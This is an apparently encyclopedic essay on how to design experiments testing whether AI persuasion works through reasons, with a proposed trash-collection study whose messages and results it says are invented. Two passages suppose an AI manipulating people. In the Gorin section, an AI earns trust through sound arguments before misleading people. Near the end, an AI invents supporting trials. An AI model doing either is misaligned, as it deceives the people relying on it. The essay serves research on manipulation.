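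## Which dimension a test of AI persuasion should vary

To test whether an AI persuades people through reasons, a researcher can vary how well its arguments are supported, how desirable the promised outcomes are, or both. The choice depends partly on what it means to respond to a reason, which philosophers have studied in work on moral responsibility and manipulation.

### Recognizing a reason and acting on it

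The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza (1998) argue in *Moral Responsibility for Actions* that people are responsible for an action only if it comes from a process that responds to reasons. They divide this responsiveness into receptivity, which is recognizing a reason, and reactivity, which is choosing in accordance with it.

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain the idea with a concert ticket that you buy for $50. To test whether you were receptive to reasons, Fischer and Ravizza would ask what you would have thought at other prices. You would presumably have seen that $5 million was too much. But if you would not have seen that $6 million was also too much, the way you judge prices would be odd. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require an understandable pattern in the reasons a person recognizes. For reactivity, they require only one possible situation in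 which the person would recognize a sufficient reason and act on it.

A test of reason-responsiveness also depends on what people would have thought if the reasons had been different. Nobody can read two versions of a message for the first time, so researchers give each version to a different group of similar people and compare the results. Ratings of likelihood show whether readers recognize poor support (receptivity), and attitudes show whether they react to it (reactivity). Sorm's readers rated a source with an irrelevant doctorate as less competent but accepted the source's claims anyway, so they seem to have been receptive but not reactive. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains that people who make the right decision but fail to act on it also fall short on reactivity, so a full test would measure behavior too.

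Fischer and Ravizza's account requires the person's way of deciding to stay the same across the imagined situations. This is a problem for experiments that ask about each argument in turn. The Nijmegen students who had to stop and rate every argument were probably reading differently from those who just read the article, so their answers are weak evidence of how people respond when nobody asks them to rate arguments.

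Todd and Tognazzini object that a person can respond to reasons in general and still be blind to the one that matters. They imagine a man called Tony who can recognize anyone's pain as a reason not to slap that person, unless that person is you. Tony seems to satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, but it would be unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see. The same problem arises if he is blind to a whole type of reason. As one possible repair, Todd and Tognazzini consider requiring that the person can recognize the reason that is actually present.

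The credulous reader described at the start similarly fails to see that an unsupported promise is a poor reason. If the worry is that people will believe an AI without good grounds, the experiment has to vary how good the grounds are.

### Manipulation with good reasons

The Google DeepMind researchers followed a common view in philosophy when they defined manipulation as getting around a person's ability to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this view is hard to make precise. If manipulation has to bypass reasoning entirely, the definition covers hypnosis and subliminal messages (at least as people imagine them) but hardly any everyday manipulation, whereas including every influence that isn't rational would make dressing up for a job interview count as manipulation.

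The entry lists exaggerating an option's advantages as an everyday manipulative tactic. People who fall for this are still weighing advantages, but with the wrong information. An effect of desirability on attitudes could therefore come from manipulation even if the audience was reasoning.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, goes further and argues that people can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments. In one of Gorin's cases, someone plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. To gain the friend's trust, the liar spends those months giving sensible advice and making true, easily checked claims. The friend has good reason to trust the liar and reasons well throughout. Gorin still thinks the friend is being manipulated, because a manipulator cares only whether a reason works, and good reasons often work.

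An experiment on how the friend responds to the good advice would find nothing wrong, whether the advice is manipulative from the start or becomes part of the manipulation only when the lie is told. An AI could likewise give people well-supported arguments on many small matters, then use the trust it gained to mislead them on a large one.

Gorin later proposed that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. An AI that argues for whichever side the researchers assign seems to fit this description, since it would make the same recommendation even if the evidence pointed the other way. A defense lawyer does too, but few people would call that manipulation, because everyone in court knows the lawyer's job. To test the AI itself, researchers could reverse the evidence it has and see whether its advice changes.

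A reason-responsiveness test, by contrast, examines the audience. Akbulut and colleagues write that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the audience's scrutiny. If that is right, worse evidence should persuade people less, which an experiment can check.

### The case for desirability

The practical argument for varying desirability is that readers notice it. Even someone reading quickly will see that saving lives is better than saving a little time. Responding to desirability is also part of reasoning well, since Gorin counts judging options by our own values and preferences among our rational capacities.

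But an AI can easily promise more, and researchers have no outside standard for how much a better promise should persuade, because two people can value the same outcome differently without either being mistaken. If promising a better outcome raises support for a policy by ten points, nobody can say whether that is too much. Part of the rise may also come from wishful thinking, since students in the Connecticut experiments found attractive promises easier to believe.

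### How far evidence should move a belief

For support, there is a standard that doesn't depend on pretests. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim C after someone learns a piece of evidence e:

P(C | e) = P(e | C) × P(C) / [P(e | C) × P(C) + P(e | not C) × P(not C)]

Here P(C) is the probability of the claim before the evidence, and P(e | C) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true. The rule is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

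odds after = odds before × P(e | C) / P(e | not C)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Hahn gives the example of arguing that a drug is safe because clinical trials have found no side effects. If nobody has run any trials, no trial will have found side effects whether or not the drug is safe, so the ratio is 1 and the argument is worthless. If researchers have run ten trials, they would probably have caught an unsafe drug, so the same words make a good argument.

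Now take an invented policy. A city is considering whether to collect trash at night, and an AI argues that ambulances would then reach patients sooner, because garbage trucks would no longer block the streets at rush hour. Suppose that a reader gives this a probability of 0.4, which is odds of 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67. The AI then describes a trial in another city, which switched to night collection in districts picked at random. Ambulances in those districts became faster. The reader thinks this result would have a probability of 0.6 if night collection really helps ambulances and 0.1 if it doesn't:

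likelihood ratio = 0.6 / 0.1 = 6
odds after = 0.67 × 6 = 4
probability after = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

Suppose instead that the city ran the trial in districts where new bypasses had just opened. The bypasses alone could have made the ambulances faster, so the result is about as probable either way, say 0.6. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the reader should stay at 0.4.

Readers will start with different opinions, but this doesn't affect the comparison. Whatever their odds were before, the odds after the random trial should be six times the odds after the bypass trial. This makes it possible to score people's responses:

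score = ln(odds after good support / odds after poor support) / ln(6)

The logarithm, ln, makes the score 0 for people who ignore the difference and 1 for people who respond exactly as the standard prescribes. If readers put the probability at 60% after the random trial and 50% after the bypass trial, the odds are 1.5 and 1. The score is ln(1.5) / ln(6) ≈ 0.23, so they have made just under a quarter of the adjustment they should have made. (For a whole group, researchers would average each person's log odds, after changing answers of 0% and 100% to something like 1% and 99%, because the logarithm is otherwise infinite.)

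Hahn gives two reasons to accept the standard. First, people whose probabilities break the rules can end up accepting a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Second, following the rules minimizes error, if error is the squared distance between a probability and the truth, so anyone who wants accurate beliefs has a reason to follow them.

The difficult part is choosing numbers such as 0.6 and 0.1. *Rational argument, rational inference* describes two methods. One, used by Harris, Hsu and Madsen, is to ask the participants for estimates. People read arguments that a policy was bad because Hitler had introduced it, and rated how convincing the arguments should be. They then estimated what share of bad policies and what share of good policies Hitler had been responsible for. Predictions from these estimates accounted for 92% of the variation in ratings between topics. The fit is close,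 but there were only five topics and the ratings were averages, so it doesn't show that each person reasoned this way.

Harris and Hahn used a task that specified the probabilities. They showed people maps on which witnesses of known reliability had marked where a body might be, and asked how likely the body was to be in a certain area. Bayesian predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the answers.

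For the trash trial, researchers could collect estimates from both participants and transport experts. Participants' own estimates show whether they draw the right conclusion from their assumptions. Someone who thought that bypasses never affect traffic could pass that test and still be badly wrong about the trial, which the experts' estimates would reveal.

Most people probably won't score 1. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarizes decades of research in which people overreacted to striking or recent information, or clung to what they already believed. The score is still useful for comparing people, topics and AI systems.

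### Why vary both

The main argument against varying only support is that readers may miss the flaws in poor support. If good and poor support persuade equally well, people may have read the evidence and misjudged it, or they may have clicked through without reading. Likelihood ratings can't distinguish these explanations, because both kinds of reader would give the same ratings whether the support was good or poor.

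Varying desirability in the same experiment helps to distinguish people who can't judge support from people who didn't read the argument. If promising a better outcome persuades people more, they must have read at least what the AI promised, though perhaps not the evidence for it. If neither desirability nor support makes any difference, people may not have been reading, so the result is poor evidence that they can't judge support.

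Researchers should therefore vary both desirability and support, and base their conclusion about reasons on the effect of support. If they can vary only one, they should vary support and afterwards ask participants a simple question about what the message promised.

### A design for one policy

The following design is this reference's own proposal, and its messages, trial and predicted results are invented. Each participant reads one reply from an AI about collecting trash at night. One version is:

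> The city should collect trash at night instead of in the morning. Ambulances would reach patients two minutes sooner, because garbage trucks would no longer block the streets at rush hour. A city of similar size tried this in 20 randomly chosen districts throughout 2025. Ambulances reached patients in those districts two minutes sooner than in 2024, while times in 20 other districts did not change.

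The other versions replace only these words:

| What varies | Version above | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 20 districts picked at random in January | 20 districts where bypasses opened in January |
| Desirability | Ambulances reach patients sooner | Couriers reach customers sooner |

The four combinations have the same number of words and the same figures, and each gives a single reason for the same recommendation. This removes most of the confounds listed earlier. Both outcomes are good, so better support should never make attitudes less favorable, unlike in the larger Nijmegen experiment, where it could. Both outcomes depend on emptier streets, so readers should find them about equally likely. A fifth group reads no message and provides a baseline, which several of the earlier experiments lacked.

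The researchers would need two pretests. In the first, people who haven't read about the trial rate how likely and how desirable each outcome is. If they think couriers would benefit from emptier streets but ambulances with sirens would not, the researchers would need to choose different outcomes. In the second, people see the random trial and the bypass trial side by side and say which is better evidence. If most can't tell, the flaw is too subtle for the main experiment.

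Participants in the main experiment would answer three questions, with the message still on the screen so that they don't have to rely on memory:

1. How much do you favor collecting trash at night, from 0 to 100?
2. How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that this would get ambulances to patients (or couriers to customers) two minutes sooner?
3. How good or bad would that be, from −3 to +3?

The attitude question comes first because asking about likelihood may make people check the evidence. Another group could answer the likelihood question first. If support affected attitudes only in that group, that would mean people can use the evidence but need a reminder to look at it.

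The table below shows how much each message would contribute to readers' attitudes under the expectancy-value model. Readers who respond to support put the likelihood at 0.8 after the random trial and 0.4 after the bypass trial, and other readers put it at 0.8 after both. Readers who respond to promises value faster ambulances at +3 and faster couriers at +1, and other readers value both at +2.

| Readers respond to | Ambulances, good support | Ambulances, poor support | Couriers, good support | Couriers, poor support |
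|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support and promises | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Promises only | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Support only | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Real differences would be much smaller, because people have other reasons to like or dislike night collection, such as the noise, so the pattern matters more than the numbers. The two middle columns compare a large benefit with poor support to a small benefit with good support. Readers who respond only to promises strongly prefer the large one, and readers who respond only to support prefer the small one. The gap between these two columns equals the difference between the average effects of desirability and support. That difference depends on how much each one varies, so a preference for the ambulances would not prove that desirability matters more in general.

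Averages can't show whether everyone responds a little to support or a few people respond a lot. To find out, researchers could give each participant messages on several policies, with good support for some and poor support for others. They need several policies anyway, because a result from one might depend on something peculiar to ambulances or bypasses. An AI could draft the messages from the same template, as long as people check that the versions match.

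The likelihood ratings help to interpret the attitudes. If poor support lowers likelihood ratings but not attitudes, readers noticed the flaw but it did not change their attitudes, or changed them too little to detect. If it lowers attitudes but not likelihood ratings, something else about the wording may be responsible, such as "picked at random" sounding scientific.

### How many participants

The key comparison is between good and poor support for faster ambulances, where the model predicts the largest effect of support. Under the power rule used for the Nijmegen experiments, reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups takes about 390 people in each, and a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 in each. The test has five groups, one for each of the four versions and one without a message. If they are equal in size, it would need about 1,950 people in total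 to detect a difference of 0.2, or 7,850 to detect a difference of 0.1.

It would be safer to plan for a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, O'Keefe reports on 65 studies of messages that mention an opposing argument without answering it. These messages were slightly less persuasive than messages that left the argument out, with an average correlation of −.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations. A message that mentions the bypasses and moves on is similar.

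Researchers would need still more people to find out whether support matters more for ambulances than for couriers. If the effect of support were 0.2 for ambulances and a third of that for couriers, as in the first row of the table, the effects would differ by about 0.13. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 1,760 people per version.

Measuring attitudes before the message as well as after it would reduce the number of participants needed. If the two ratings correlate at .7, an analysis that adjusts for the earlier rating needs only about half as many participants (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). But people who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant to change it.

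### Rights, invented evidence and open conversation

Some arguments about trash collection don't rely on consequences. If the city has promised its trash collectors daytime work, someone could oppose the change because it would break that promise, regardless of its effect on ambulances. Researchers could vary the support for this argument too, for example by citing either a signed contract or a rumor. But readers would have no predicted outcome to rate for likelihood and desirability, so the design above doesn't fit, and its results might not apply to arguments about rights or fairness.

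Invented evidence causes a different problem. The likelihood ratio of 6 assumes that the trial took place, but the reader knows only that an AI described one. Hahn makes a similar point about authorities, whose word is evidence only if they would be less likely to give it when the claim is false. Suppose that whenever the AI can't find a favorable trial, there is a 50% chance that it will make one up. The probability that it describes a favorable trial is then:

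if the claim is true: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8
if the claim is false: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 1.45, so the reader's probability should rise only from 0.4 to 0.49. A weak response to good support could therefore be sensible distrust of the AI. Researchers can look into this by asking participants how likely they think the trial is to have happened. People who respond strongly to good support, however, may be easy to mislead with a made-up trial that sounds well designed.

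The versions are also hard to keep matched in an open conversation. A participant might ask how the other city chose its districts, and the AI might admit the problem, evade it or bring up a new argument. Researchers could script the AI's first message and then let the conversation continue freely, measuring attitudes after the first message and again at the end.

Measuring opinions only at the end of a conversation could miss part of the effect. Moore and colleagues asked people for their opinion after every message from an AI, and sorted 84 of these people into two groups by how their opinions had changed. The opinions of 44 people barely changed, while the other 40 changed their opinions a lot early on and then moved partway back. This shows that early changes can partly fade within a single conversation. It doesn't prove that there are two kinds of people, because the sorting method produces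 as many groups as researchers ask for.

Questioning participants often may make them think harder or try to stay consistent. Taking a single rating after the first message limits this problem. The four versions are also matched only up to that point, because what each participant reads afterwards depends partly on what they asked.
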